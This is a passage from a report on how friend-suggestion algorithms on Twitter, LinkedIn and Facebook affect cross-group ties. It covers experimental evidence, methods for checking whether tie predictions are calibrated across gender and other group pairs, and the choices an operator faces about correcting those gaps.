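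The different suggestions produced clearly different networks only among people who followed all 20 suggested accounts, many of them probably by pressing a "follow all" button. These people made up about 2 percent of eligible users, or roughly 10,000 people. The accounts they followed had an average similarity of 0.084 in the high-similarity version and 0.051 in the low-similarity version, and the gap persisted over time. The version made little difference among people who ended up following 30 accounts, combining the suggested accounts with others.

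More varied networks did not measurably change how many people stayed or how many posts and likes they made. The result for staying is compatible with the low-similarity version keeping anywhere from 7 percent fewer users after three months than the high-similarity version to 4 percent more. In ordinary Twitter data, people with more varied networks had been more likely to stay, so most of that pattern probably arises because the people who build such networks differ from those who don't.

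This is some evidence that more varied suggestions do not drive people away, at least among those who accept suggestions in bulk. It does not show that variety increases cross-group ties, because the experiment did not record gender or ethnicity, and two accounts with no followers in common can belong to people who share both.

LinkedIn has also studied the variety of its suggestions. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells report that Huang and colleagues found more varied suggestions to be less accurate but associated with higher engagement. The study measured variety by features such as the number of separate clusters among the suggested people. The Twitter experiment is a reason not to assume that variety caused the higher engagement.

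Platforms can also change what they show about a person, not just whom they suggest. In another randomised experiment, a social network varied how prominently it showed users what they had in common with someone who was not yet a friend. Showing this information led to more friend requests and friendships, and the effect was especially strong for pairs with little in common. On X, Mosleh and colleagues found that a visible common contact also made people more likely to follow back. Such cues might help cross-group ties, since members of different groups often have less in common. But the experiment is only indirect evidence, because two people of the same ethnicity can also have little in common.

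### Weak ties and job moves on LinkedIn

In the largest experiments on friend suggestions, LinkedIn randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of People You May Know. Researchers, some of whom worked for LinkedIn, later used these experiments to study weak ties, which link people who have few mutual connections or rarely interact.

The experiments came in two waves. The first, in 2015, covered more than 4 million people, almost all in the United States, who made over 19 million new connections. The second, in 2019, covered more than 16 million people around the world, who made about 2 billion new connections, applied for jobs more than 70 million times and started 600,000 new jobs.

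The versions gave different weights to LinkedIn's predictions of invitation, acceptance and later interaction, and some also used new sources of data. As a result, some versions led members to form more weak ties and others fewer. The researchers measured the strength of a tie from the network before it formed:

Strength = mutual connections / (connections of one + connections of the other − mutual connections − 2)

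Two members with 300 and 200 connections, 10 of them mutual, have a tie strength of 10 / 488, or about 0.02. With one mutual connection, the strength is about 0.002. The researchers split new ties at the median into weak and strong ones. They also measured how intensely two members messaged each other after connecting.

The researchers counted a job move as coming through a tie if the member joined a company where the other person had already worked at least a year earlier, and the two had been connected for at least a year before the move. Because members did not choose their version of the algorithm, the researchers could compare versions to estimate the effect of the additional ties.

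Moderately weak ties were the most useful for finding jobs. The chance that a new tie led to a job rose with the number of mutual connections up to about ten, then fell. Ties between people who rarely exchanged messages helped more than ties between people who often did. A simple comparison without the experiment had suggested that strong ties were the most useful. Weak ties also led to more job applications, and their advantage was clearest in more digital industries.

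In experiments like this, changing suggestions for some people also alters the networks of people in the comparison group, a problem called interference. Zhang and colleagues criticise ordinary experiments on suggestions for this reason. To limit interference, the LinkedIn researchers counted only the ties that each member initiated and checked that members in different groups received similar numbers of requests. These steps address the immediate effects, but not friendships that people later make through a suggested contact.

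Weak ties are a better stand-in for cross-group ties than popularity is. In the invented network of 10,000 people, own-group pairs have about twice as many mutual friends as cross-group pairs, so a tie with few mutual friends is more likely to cross group lines. A version of the algorithm that produced more weak ties probably also produced somewhat more cross-group ones, but weak ties can also connect people in the same group, such as two White men in different cities with one mutual connection. The published results compare industries and don't include the number of ties between men and women or between ethnic groups.

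Cross-group ties could also matter for jobs. If a minority's suggestions come mainly from a small circle with many mutual connections, its members may miss the ties that most often lead to work. This is a plausible inference from the experiment, but the researchers did not test it.

### A dispute over contact import

The newest evidence on homophily and friend-finding comes from a dispute between Facebook and Google. In its early years, Facebook asked new users for access to their email accounts and found which of their contacts were already members, so that users could connect with all of them at once. In November 2010, Google blocked the automatic import of Gmail contacts because Facebook did not share its own user data in return. Users could still import contacts from other services, such as Yahoo! Mail and Hotmail. In April 2012, Facebook replaced contact import with algorithmic suggestions.

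The dispute changed contact import, not how Facebook ranked suggestions. *Socializing Alone* (Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change in friendship recommendations, which is reasonable in the broad sense that contact import was one way for Facebook to show people others they might know. But operators can't learn from the study how a ranking algorithm affects homophily.

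Enikolopov and colleagues used county data because they had no records of individual friendships. During the dispute, two new users with Gmail accounts had more trouble finding each other than two users of another email service. Two counties where Gmail was popular should therefore have gained fewer Facebook ties with each other. The researchers estimated each email service's popularity from Google searches and found that such pairs of counties did have fewer Facebook ties in 2016 than would otherwise be expected. Gmail's popularity before the dispute mostly did not predict fewer ties.

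They then calculated how similar each pair of counties was, using twelve characteristics that included race, education, income, age and voting. In some counties, the block mainly made it harder to connect with dissimilar places, while in others it mainly affected ties with similar places. The first group should have ended up with more online homophily, which the study defines as the average similarity between a county and the other counties where its residents have Facebook friends, weighted by the number of friends.

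The researchers compared counties that were one standard deviation apart in how strongly the dispute pushed them towards homophily. A standard deviation is a common unit for how much places typically differ. The more strongly affected counties differed in these ways:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Online homophily, 2016 | 31% of a standard deviation higher |
| Visits to Facebook, early 2016 | 20% higher |
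| Visits to bars and restaurants, 2019 | 6.7% lower |
| Friendships between poorer and richer people, 2022 | 17% of a standard deviation lower |

The effect on homophily was almost the same in data from 2020, eight years after the dispute ended. This fits the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, in which the effects of suggestions lasted because people kept meeting through the ties that suggestions had created. The dispute had no significant effect on the total number of Facebook connections, so it seems to have changed whom people connected with more than how many connections they had.

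The more affected counties also had fewer visits to live sports events and amusement parks, and more visits to gyms and golf facilities. The researchers found no effect on visits to places of worship. They think that people who enjoyed Facebook more spent less time going out with friends, which left those friends with fewer people to go out with.

Dividing the effect on outings by the effect on homophily, the researchers estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in homophily reduces visits to bars and restaurants by about 25 percent. This assumes that the dispute affected outings only through homophily, so its other effects on Facebook use would have to be negligible, which is hard to check. The smaller figure, 6.7 percent, does not need that assumption.

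The researchers controlled for demographic and political characteristics. They also repeated the analysis with email popularity from before the dispute and found small, insignificant effects, which makes it less likely that the main result arose simply because Gmail users lived in different sorts of places.

Homophily between counties can differ from homophily between people. If two large cities are in similar counties, a friendship between a Black resident of one and a White resident of the other counts towards county homophily, even though it is a cross-group tie. A friendship between two White people counts against it if one lives in a rich suburb and the other in a poor rural county.

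The result for income is more direct. It uses Chetty and colleagues' measure of how many of poorer people's friends are richer, averaged over each county, so it is the only result from these live-platform studies that counts cross-group ties among ordinary users, though only by class. It suggests that a small change in how people find their first online contacts can affect mixing for years. However, the change came from importing email contacts, and a ranking system might have had a different effect.

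### Politics, ethnicity and gender

Outside researchers can't change a platform's suggestions, but they can create accounts that accept them. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used this method on Twitter during the 2022 US midterm elections, with pairs of automated accounts. Both accounts in a pair started from the same initial friend, and there were ten initial friends in all. Twice a day, one account in each pair followed six people suggested by Who to Follow, while the other followed six people chosen at random from those its friends had recently retweeted.

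This design compares suggestions with another way of finding accounts. The 2025 paper focuses on the posts that the accounts then saw, while *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) examines whom the accounts followed and how partisan those people were. The accounts that accepted suggestions ended up in dense networks where many people followed one another, but these networks were less politically uniform than those of accounts that grew through retweets.

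The suggestions therefore produced more mixing in political ties than the alternative did. That alternative was probably quite one-sided, since the accounts began by following politicians, and people often retweet those they agree with. The automated accounts also accepted every suggestion, so the audit shows what Twitter offered, not what people would have chosen.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts were most visible on Twitter before it became X, describes an audit in which Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 automated accounts on X during the 2024 presidential election. In that audit, right-leaning accounts benefited most when the platform showed posts from people the user did not follow. This result concerns posts in the feed, not suggestions of people to follow.

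No experiment published between 2024 and 2026 appears to have varied friend suggestions and counted the resulting ties by gender or ethnicity. Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill's LinkedIn experiment varied the photo on the connection request, not the suggestions. The Facebook data of Bailey, Johnston and colleagues don't show which ties began with a suggestion. LinkedIn has also tested whether its predictions are calibrated across groups, which measures the model's accuracy rather than the resulting ties.

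### How the evidence leans

The table lists the studies by outcome. The last column shows whether researchers observed cross-group ties or only a stand-in.

| Outcome | Platform and study | What differed | Result | Cross-group ties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ties and popularity | Twitter in 2010, Su and colleagues | Before and after suggestions began | 22% more follows, with the largest gains for popular accounts | No |
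| Popularity and network structure | IBM, Daly and colleagues | Four algorithms, each shown to about 600 people | Friend-of-friend suggestions favoured popular users | No |
| Closeness and variety of contacts | Tumblr, Aiello and Barbieri | Recommended and unprompted follows | Recommended contacts were closer and more popular, but varied more between people | No |
| Size and diversity of networks | Kwai, Wang and colleagues | Randomised friend suggestions | Larger, denser and more diversified networks | No, only the viewer's gender |
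| Similarity of contacts | Twitter in 2016, Su and colleagues | How similar 20 suggestions were | Clear change only among the 2% who followed all 20 | No |
| Weak ties and jobs | LinkedIn in 2015 and 2019 | Versions of the ranking | Moderately weak ties led to the most job moves | No |
| Homophily and friendships between classes | Facebook, Enikolopov and colleagues | Import of Gmail contacts | More homophily between counties, fewer friendships between poorer and richer people | By class, as county averages |
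| Politics of accounts followed | Twitter in 2022, *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* | Following suggestions or following retweeted people | Suggestions gave less uniform networks | By party, for automated accounts |

Suggestions probably increase the number of cross-group ties, because they add ties overall and few networks are completely segregated. But the share of ties that cross group lines can still fall. If 20 percent of Twitter's 7.7 million daily follows crossed group lines before suggestions launched, and only a tenth of the additional 1.8 million did, the number of cross-group follows would have risen from 1.54 million to 1.72 million a day while their share fell from 20 to 18 percent. An operator that reported only the number could make growing segregation look like progress.

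The evidence on the share of ties that cross groups is weaker. It slightly favours the view that suggested ties are less mixed than ties people form unprompted, at least where the platform relies on mutual contacts. Recommended contacts on Tumblr were much closer to the user's existing contacts than unprompted ones were, and suggestions increased triadic closure on Twitter. The political audit suggests the opposite, although it compared suggestions with retweets. The Kwai experiment might too, depending on who the new contacts were.

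This conclusion is tentative because it rests on very little evidence. The table includes no randomised results on ties between men and women or between ethnic groups. The class result comes from county averages and a change to contact import, and the party result comes from automated accounts that accepted whatever Twitter offered. A single large experiment that counted ties by gender or ethnicity could reverse the conclusion.

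## Checking whether predictions are calibrated across groups

Any platform that ranks candidates by predicted probability can compare its predictions with what people then did, even without an experiment on cross-group ties. If a model underestimates how likely a man and a woman are to connect, the ranking leaves some of these pairs off the list. If it overestimates that probability, these pairs displace candidates who would have become ties more often.

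### Three levels of calibration

Let S be the score, meaning the predicted probability that a tie forms once the platform shows a suggestion. Let Y be 1 if the tie forms and 0 if it doesn't. A model is calibrated overall if

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every score s

The vertical bar means "among pairs where", so among all pairs with a score of 0.20, a tie should form 20 percent of the time. Calibration by the recommended member's group is stricter, because the same has to hold separately for each group g:

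P(Y = 1 | S = s, recommended member in g) = s, for every s and g

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly looser version of calibration, called predictive parity. It requires only that people with the same score have the same outcomes whatever their group. If pairs scored 0.20 connect 15 percent of the time whether the recommended person is a man or a woman, predictive parity holds, although the score is too high for both groups. Such an error does no harm to a ranking by one score, but it can distort a formula that combines several predictions, such as the one LinkedIn published for People You May Know.

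Group-pair calibration also takes the viewer's group into account:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, viewer in g, recommended member in h) = s, for every s, g and h

With two genders, there are four combinations to check at each score, and with four ethnic groups there are sixteen. The order matters, so a man who sees a woman's name and a woman who sees a man's name are separate cases.

A model that gave every pair the average rate would be calibrated overall but useless for ranking, so operators check calibration alongside a measure of ranking accuracy.

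The word "calibration" has another meaning in research on recommender systems. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) surveys work that uses it to mean that the mix of suggested items matches the user's past preferences. A friend recommender calibrated in this sense would show a viewer whose friends are 80 percent women a list that is 80 percent women, which would tend to preserve the existing mix.

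### A score that is right on average and wrong for every pair

In an invented log, 1,200 of the pairs that a platform showed had a score of 0.20:

| Viewer | Recommended member | Pairs | Ties formed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Woman | 400 | 96 | 24% |
| Woman | Man | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Man | Woman | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Man | Man | 400 | 96 | 24% |

Exactly 20 percent of the pairs connected (240 of 1,200), so the score is right overall. It is also right for recommended women (120 ties from 600 pairs), for recommended men, and for viewers of each gender. Only a breakdown by pair type shows that the score is too low for own-group pairs, which connect 24 percent of the time, and much too high for cross-group pairs, which connect 12 percent of the time.

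Suppose the platform shows a viewer the top three of six candidates, and the model makes the same proportional error at every score, so that own-group pairs connect 1.2 times as often as predicted and cross-group pairs 0.6 times as often. To correct a score of 0.20, the operator replaces it with 0.24 for own-group pairs and 0.12 for cross-group pairs. The last column gives the corrected scores in the opposite case, where own-group pairs scored 0.20 connect 18 percent of the time and cross-group pairs 24 percent. The overall rate is again 20 percent.

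| Candidate | Original score | Corrected, if the model overrated cross-group pairs | Corrected, if the model underrated them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-group, first | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Cross-group, first | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Own-group, second | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Cross-group, second | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Own-group, third | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Cross-group, third | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

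The original top three include one cross-group candidate. If the model had overrated cross-group pairs, the correction removes that candidate and the viewer sees only candidates from their own group. If the model had underrated them, the correction puts two cross-group candidates in the top three. The expected number of ties from the three suggestions rises from 0.66 to 0.72 in the first case and to 0.71 in the second. An operator can't tell in advance which case applies, and whether to make a correction that reduces mixing is a separate decision.

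Sorting pairs only into own-group and cross-group can also hide miscalibration. Suppose women connect with suggested men 18 percent of the time, and men connect with suggested women 6 percent of the time. The cross-group average is still 12 percent, so correcting predictions to 0.12 would underrate suggestions of men to women and overrate suggestions of women to men by a factor of two. A test by the recommended member's gender would show only a mild difference, 22 percent for men and 18 percent for women. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different standard, which requires the model to predict own-group and cross-group ties at similar rates. A system could meet that standard while giving particular pairs of groups very unequal exposure.

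### Reading calibration from the logs

Comparing the average success of suggested men with that of suggested women can give the wrong answer about whether predictions are calibrated. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, illustrate this with an employer who hires everyone whose chance of doing well is at least 0.6. Four people from one group qualify, with an average chance of 0.75, and twelve from another group qualify, with an average of 0.78. Both groups faced the same bar, and the averages differ only because more people in the second group were far above it. With a different spread of ability in the second group, its average would be 0.83 under the same rule.

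Their solution comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1957 work on discrimination, which compares people at the margin of a decision. In a ranked list every score is a margin, because a small change in score can move someone up or down a place. So the test compares people who have the same score. Exact matches are too rare, and Yu and Saint-Jacques divided the scores into ten bands of equal size and fitted an equation within each:

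Outcome = a + b × (recommended member is a woman) + c × (gender unknown) + d × score

The last term accounts for the remaining differences in score within a band. If b is positive, women do better than men with the same score, so the model's scores for women are too low.

They ran the test on an old version of People You May Know, whose score combined invitations, acceptances and later interactions. Women had better outcomes than men with similar scores, so the model underrated women, though LinkedIn withheld the size of the difference. The same test showed that an old version of LinkedIn's InstaJob, which notifies members about new jobs, underrated men.

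To extend the equation to pairs, the operator replaces the term for women with separate terms for three of the four gender combinations and uses the fourth as the reference. In the invented log, if the reference is women who see women, the terms would be −12 percentage points for both kinds of cross-group pair and 0 for men who see men.

Splitting the data this finely requires many observations. In the log, 200 women saw a suggested man with a score of 0.20. The score predicted 40 ties, and 24 formed. Chance alone would typically move that count by five or six, so a shortfall of 16 is fairly strong evidence of miscalibration. To distinguish a gap of one percentage point from chance at this score, the operator needs about 6,400 suggestions in each cell. With ten score bands, four gender combinations require about 256,000 suggestions if they are spread evenly, and sixteen ethnic combinations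 require about a million. Cells that pair two small minorities will be the first to have too few suggestions.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes a measure that does not require choosing score bands. It sorts the pairs by score, finds the range of scores in which total outcomes and total predictions differ most, and divides that difference by the number of pairs. Dividing the result by the variation that chance would produce shows how strong the evidence of miscalibration is. In the paper's example, two models both have an error of 0.05, but this is 20 times the chance variation for one and only twice for the other, so the second error could be due to sampling. In large samples, a perfectly calibrated model averages about 1.6 on this scale. The researchers calculate this ratio for every group and report the largest, which identifies the group with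 the strongest evidence of miscalibration.

Both versions are necessary, because a very large platform will find strong evidence of errors too small to matter. Weighting each group by its share of the data creates the opposite problem and can hide large errors in small groups. The usual band-by-band error, which *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also uses, weights each band by its size. If groups were weighted the same way, an 8-point error in a group with 1 percent of the pairs would add only 0.08 points to the total.

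Wrong labels make the gap look smaller than it is, as they do when researchers measure segregation. If 10 percent of the gender labels in the invented log were wrong at random, the measured rates would be 23 percent for own-group pairs and 16 percent for cross-group pairs instead of 24 and 12. A correction based on those figures would remove only part of the error. LinkedIn considered adding random noise to members' gender data for privacy, since the effect of a known amount of noise can be subtracted from a group average. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues rejected using noisy labels for the correction itself, because the company would then knowingly give some people the wrong score.

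### LinkedIn's correction to "People Also Viewed"

The most complete public account of such a correction concerns LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" list. The list appears beside a member's profile and is LinkedIn's second-largest source of profile views. In 2023, Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues reported that women on the list had better outcomes than men with the same score, a gap the company measured at 13.3 percent.

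The engineers looked for a cause before they changed anything. They ruled out missing data on women, who were 45.3 percent of the recommended members, and an audit found no input that the model should not have used. They then built a small decision tree that sorted suggestions into eight groups by how far outcomes differed from predictions. The most informative splits were on the gender of the recommended member and the gender of the person whose profile the viewer was reading.

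LinkedIn's policy was to use gender only if nothing else worked. The engineers reasoned that gender must affect outcomes through something measurable, such as the probability that people click on a profile, so a model with that information would not need to know anyone's gender. They tested several versions of this approach and, for comparison, some methods that did use gender. Their measure of ranking accuracy is similar to the one VK's engineers used, and chance is 50 percent.

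| Method | Uses gender | Ranking accuracy | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 65.1% | 13.3% |
| Fill in missing data with overall averages | No | 64.8% | 13.2% |
| Add a large set of standard member features | No | 66.8% | 13.1% |
| Add features chosen by causal analysis | No | 65.2% | 11.8% |
| Add features chosen by how much they shift predictions | No | 65.5% | 10.7% |
| Fill in missing data with averages for each gender | Yes | 65.0% | 8.4% |
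| Add the standard features and gender | Yes | 66.8% | 4.6% |
| Add gender alone | Yes | 65.0% | 2.8% |
| Correct the finished scores separately by gender | Yes | 66.3% | 0% |

The best gender-blind method closed only a fifth of the gap. The large set of standard features made the model clearly more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged, so a generally better model would not have solved the problem. The available features evidently did not capture enough of the effect of gender. The engineers also warned that a new feature interacts with the existing ones and can widen the gap. Even when the model used gender as an ordinary input, 2.8 percent remained, probably because training rewards accuracy across all suggestions and does not require the scores to be right within each gender.

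LinkedIn's method adjusts the model's scores without changing the model. For each score, the engineers find how often women with that score succeeded and replace the women's score with that rate, then do the same for men. As long as higher scores go with higher success rates, the order within each group stays the same. The correction changes only how women rank relative to men, and here it moved women up.

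In a live test against the original model, the correction reduced the gap and increased total profile actions, such as clicks on a recommended profile, by 2 percent. More exposure could also have brought women unwanted messages or harassment, so the engineers measured how women responded to the people who contacted them:

| Women's responses | Original model | Corrected model | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
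| Connection requests accepted | 20.3% | 23.4% | +15% |
| Messages answered | 31.3% | 30.6% | −2% |
| Unwanted requests reported | 47 per million | 46 per million | −2% |

The engineers judged the fall in replies tolerable and found no sign of harm, but the fall in reports is too small to count as a benefit. Each version would need about 380 million observations to distinguish 46 from 47 per million. The results table gives no margin of error for any of the three rates.

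The rise in acceptance is surprisingly large. Raising women's scores adds women whom the original ranking had placed just below the cut-off. Their original scores were lower than those of the women already on the list, so the average acceptance rate should have stayed level or fallen. The model's target was broader than acceptance, so the added women may have been more willing to accept despite their lower scores.

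Another possible reason is interference, which Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge. LinkedIn assigned the correction by viewer, so the same woman could have a corrected score on one person's list and an uncorrected score on another's. If the correction brings her more requests, she may become more selective towards everyone, including viewers in the comparison group. The difference between the two groups would then not match the effect of applying the correction for all viewers. The researchers called their comparison "a reasonable heuristic" and noted that methods for two-sided markets were still an open area of research.

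The test did not establish group-pair calibration, because LinkedIn corrected only for the recommended member's gender. The model used no information about the viewer, so a man and a woman viewing the same profile would get the same score for the same recommended woman. If they respond to her differently, no correction based on her gender alone can make the score accurate for both. LinkedIn also reported no gap between male and female viewers, but that doesn't establish group-pair calibration, since the invented log has no such gap either.

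The effect on mixing is also unknown, because the shares of men and women among the viewers differed by 29 points but the paper does not report which group was larger. Suppose the correction replaces 100 recommended men with 100 women, spread evenly across viewers. If about 65 percent of the viewers are men, about 65 own-group suggestions become cross-group and about 35 cross-group suggestions become own-group, a net gain of about 30 cross-group suggestions. If about 65 percent are women, there is a net loss of about 30.

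### Pairs that nobody sees

Calibration depends on which pairs the operator checks. Platforms often check calibration at the model's output, but they use the scores later, after filters have removed many candidates. Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in the Funnel* that an advertising system's average calibration error rose from 1.6–1.9 percentage points at the model's output to about 8 points after filtering, although the model had not changed.

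Within a narrow band of scores, the change follows a simple rule:

Average error after the filter = average error before it + covariance of error and survival / share that survives

Here error means the outcome minus the score, and the covariance is positive if the filter tends to keep pairs that do better than predicted. Suppose 100 possible friends from the viewer's own group each have a score of 0.20. Half share a workplace with the viewer and connect 30 percent of the time, and the other half connect 10 percent of the time, so the score is calibrated. A filter keeps all 50 colleagues and only 10 of the others. The remaining 60 form 16 ties, a rate of 27 percent, so the score is now too low for them. If cross-group pairs with the same score still connect 20 percent of the time after filtering, the filter has created a calibration gap between same-group and cross-group pairs that the model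 did not have.

A calibrated model stays calibrated after a filter that uses only its score, because the filter adds no information about the pairs. It can become miscalibrated when a filter uses additional information about the outcome. Somani and colleagues recalibrated the scores of the candidates that passed the filters, which reduced calibration error at the point of use by 60 percent in one region and 71 percent in the other during a 20-day live test. A friend-suggestion system that filters candidates before ranking them could check calibration again just before ranking.

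The advertising team could check candidates that the filters had removed, because it labelled each pair of search query and advertisement as relevant or not under a fixed set of rules, whether or not anyone saw the advertisement. A platform can't do the same for friend suggestions, because no set of rules can determine whether two strangers would have become friends.

A friend suggestion has an outcome only if the viewer saw the name. Viewers stop scrolling at different points, and Yu and Saint-Jacques had outcomes only for people who appeared on the screen. On the hypothetical platform used earlier to find where cross-group pairs drop out, about 94 percent of cross-group candidates have no outcome because ranking left them out.

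A model can appear calibrated on the pairs the platform shows and still be badly wrong about the pairs it doesn't. Suppose the platform shows 500 cross-group pairs with a score of 0.20, and 100 of them connect. Another 10,000 cross-group pairs have a score of 0.03 and are never shown, but 12 percent of them would connect if they were. The logs contain only the first set, so the model passes the test and the platform never learns about 1,200 possible ties. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues describe how this can happen to a whole group. If its members have rarely used the platform, the data contain few successes for them, and the model gives them scores near zero. They are then not recommended, so they produce no new data.

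To learn how often low-scored pairs would connect if suggested, a platform has to suggest some of them. Data on friendships that formed without a suggestion can't be used instead, because people usually connect much less often without one.

### Calibrating every pair of groups in a changing network

LinkedIn's correction relies on past outcomes, so it goes out of date as people change jobs, gain friends and respond to new suggestions. In *From Fairness to Infinity*, Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024) developed a method that makes no assumption about how the network changes. At each step, the platform receives a pair of people, predicts whether they will be connected at the next step, and then observes the outcome. The outcomes can follow any pattern, including one that depends on the predictions.

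The guarantee applies to every pair of groups at once. In its simplest form, each person belongs to one group, and the operator divides the scores into bands. A cell is a combination of the viewer's group, the recommended member's group and a score band. In every cell, after T predictions in total:

|sum of (outcome − prediction)| ≤ √(T + 1)

The vertical lines denote absolute value. After a million predictions, the actual and predicted numbers of ties in any cell differ by at most about 1,000, averaged over a tiny amount of randomness in the method. In a cell with 100,000 predictions, that is at most about one percentage point. The bound is looser if people can belong to several overlapping groups.

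The method, called the Any Kernel algorithm, chooses each prediction based on its past errors. Suppose the next pair is a woman and a man recommended to her, and predictions are grouped into bands 0.1 wide. Earlier pairs of this kind with predictions between 0.1 and 0.2 formed 6 more ties than predicted, so those predictions were too low. Those with predictions between 0.2 and 0.3 formed 4 fewer, so those predictions were too high. The algorithm looks for the point where the accumulated error changes sign, which is 0.2 here.

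The algorithm then picks at random between a number just below 0.2 and a number just above it. To set the probabilities, it adds a small adjustment of 0.3 to each of the two accumulated errors, which gives 6.3 and −3.7. It therefore chooses the lower number 37 percent of the time and the higher one 63 percent of the time. With these odds, the next outcome is not expected to reinforce the existing errors, whether or not the two people connect. Repeating this step keeps the errors in every cell small, so the guarantee can hold without any theory of why people become friends.

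With only the group test, the algorithm would make the same prediction at any given moment for every woman viewing any man. Its predictions would be calibrated but could not rank one man above another. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the operator add tests, such as the number of mutual friends or the output of an existing neural network, and the predictions must be right on average for each of these too. Under certain conditions, they are also nearly as accurate as the platform's existing models, measured over the same sequence of pairs.

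The guarantee is much weaker for small groups, because the bound depends on the total number of predictions, not the number in the cell. In a cell with 2,000 of the million predictions, an error of 1,000 ties would be 50 percentage points. The paper also proves a tighter bound for unlikely ties. If every prediction were 2 percent, the limit would fall from 1,000 ties to about 140. That is 0.14 percentage points in the cell with 100,000 predictions but 7 points in the cell with 2,000, more than three times the predicted rate.

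The guarantee also doesn't cover what would have happened under different suggestions. Suppose cross-group pairs of a certain kind connect 12 percent of the time if the platform suggests them and 1 percent of the time if it doesn't, and the platform suggests only pairs with a prediction of at least 0.10. If the algorithm predicts 0.01 for these pairs, the platform doesn't suggest them, and 1 percent connect. If it predicts 0.12, the platform suggests them, and 12 percent connect. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated, but the second produces twelve times as many cross-group ties. Dwork and colleagues distinguish predictions that are consistent with the data they helped to create, which their method provides, from predictions that lead to the best achievable outcome, which it does not.

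The method also doesn't choose which pairs to consider. Scoring every pair in a large network is impossible, and the researchers left that choice to future work. If a platform never submits pairs linking two particular groups, the error for those groups is zero, so the guarantee holds but is meaningless.

The 2024 paper is theoretical and reports no test on a real network. It assumes that the outcome of each prediction is known before the next one is made. This would be difficult to meet on a live platform, because people may take days to answer a request and a large platform makes many predictions every second. The computation for each prediction also grows with the number of earlier ones, although an operator who tests only group pairs could avoid this by keeping a running total for each cell.

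### Corrections at production scale

Meta has since applied the same general idea, known as multicalibration, on a large scale. Its system, MCGrad, checks calibration in many overlapping groups that the operator doesn't have to list. The operator names the characteristics that matter, and the software builds decision trees that can split the data by those characteristics and by the model's score. The trees find regions where predictions and outcomes disagree, and the software adjusts the scores there. Adjusting one region can disturb calibration in another, so the process repeats until accuracy on separate data stops improving. If the first round doesn't help, the software keeps the original scores.

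For friend suggestions, an operator could specify the viewer's gender and the recommended member's gender, and the trees could then separate all four combinations. Platt scaling, the standard alternative, fits one curve for everyone, so it would leave every pair in the invented log at 0.20 because that score is correct overall.

In live tests at Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on another internal system, it reduced the calibration error for 86 percent and improved a standard measure of the quality of predicted probabilities for 89 percent. Tax and colleagues reported that by 2025 it was running on hundreds of models and producing more than a million predictions per second. These results combine many different uses, so they are good evidence that corrections of this kind are practical, but they do not show how one would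 affect friend suggestions.

*Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) applies such a correction before an algorithm chooses matches. It bases its groups on the predictions themselves, not on gender or ethnicity. The correction aims for the best matches that any adjustment of the original predictions could produce, so it doesn't guarantee that the scores are right for each pair of demographic groups.

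No platform appears to have published a live test of group-pair calibration for friend suggestions. If a platform ran such a test with MCGrad, it would still have to train the correction on suggestions people saw, which would leave out the cross-group pairs with the lowest scores.

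## Deciding whether to calibrate, leave the gap alone or favour cross-group suggestions

An operator who has measured a gap, found its source and checked the predictions still has to decide what to do. The operator can ignore groups and rank everyone with the same model, or calibrate so that predictions match how each combination of groups responds. A third option is to favour cross-group suggestions by showing more people from the other group than accurate predictions would justify. Each option benefits some users and disadvantages others, so the operator can't choose from the data alone.

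### Ignoring groups

A platform that ignores groups doesn't need to collect or guess anyone's ethnicity, so it can't leak that information or mislabel anyone. It also lets people choose their friends without judging whether they have the right mix. If predictions are already accurate for every combination of groups, adding group data would create a privacy risk without changing the suggestions.

Group data are often too sparse to use. LinkedIn has asked members about gender and disability for years, and in 2021 it began inviting US members to describe other parts of their identity. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues report that more than 10 million members had shared some of this information. Evsyukova and colleagues put LinkedIn's US membership at 199 million, so a rule that relied on these answers would cover only about one US member in twenty.

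However, a model can sort people by group without being given group labels, for example by ranking on mutual friends. At LinkedIn, corrections that did not use gender left most of the gap in place. A platform with no group data would not discover such problems.

An operator can keep most of the privacy benefit by separating the ranking from the fairness audit. LinkedIn's engineers send their model's predictions to a server that holds the demographic data and get back only the fairness results. The ranking can then run without demographic data, while the company still learns whether it treats groups alike.

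### Calibration and LinkedIn's division of responsibility

If a miscalibrated model underrates women, viewers miss contacts they would have wanted, and women get less exposure than men who are equally likely to connect. Calibration fixes this without requiring anyone to decide how mixed a network should be. It can also help the business, as it did at LinkedIn, where it slightly increased activity on profiles.

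LinkedIn's framework treats calibration as one half of fairness:

AI fairness = equal AI treatment + product equity

Equal AI treatment means that predictions are equally accurate for everyone. Product equity means working to remove barriers that some groups face. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues illustrate the difference with a recruiter whose candidate search returns 80 men and 20 women. If women are 20 percent of the qualified people, the list meets the standard of equal treatment. Someone concerned with equity might ask whether women had faced obstacles to qualifying, or whether the stated requirements were too narrow. LinkedIn responds to that concern by changing the product, for example by telling recruiters that women are underrepresented in their search and suggesting broader criteria.

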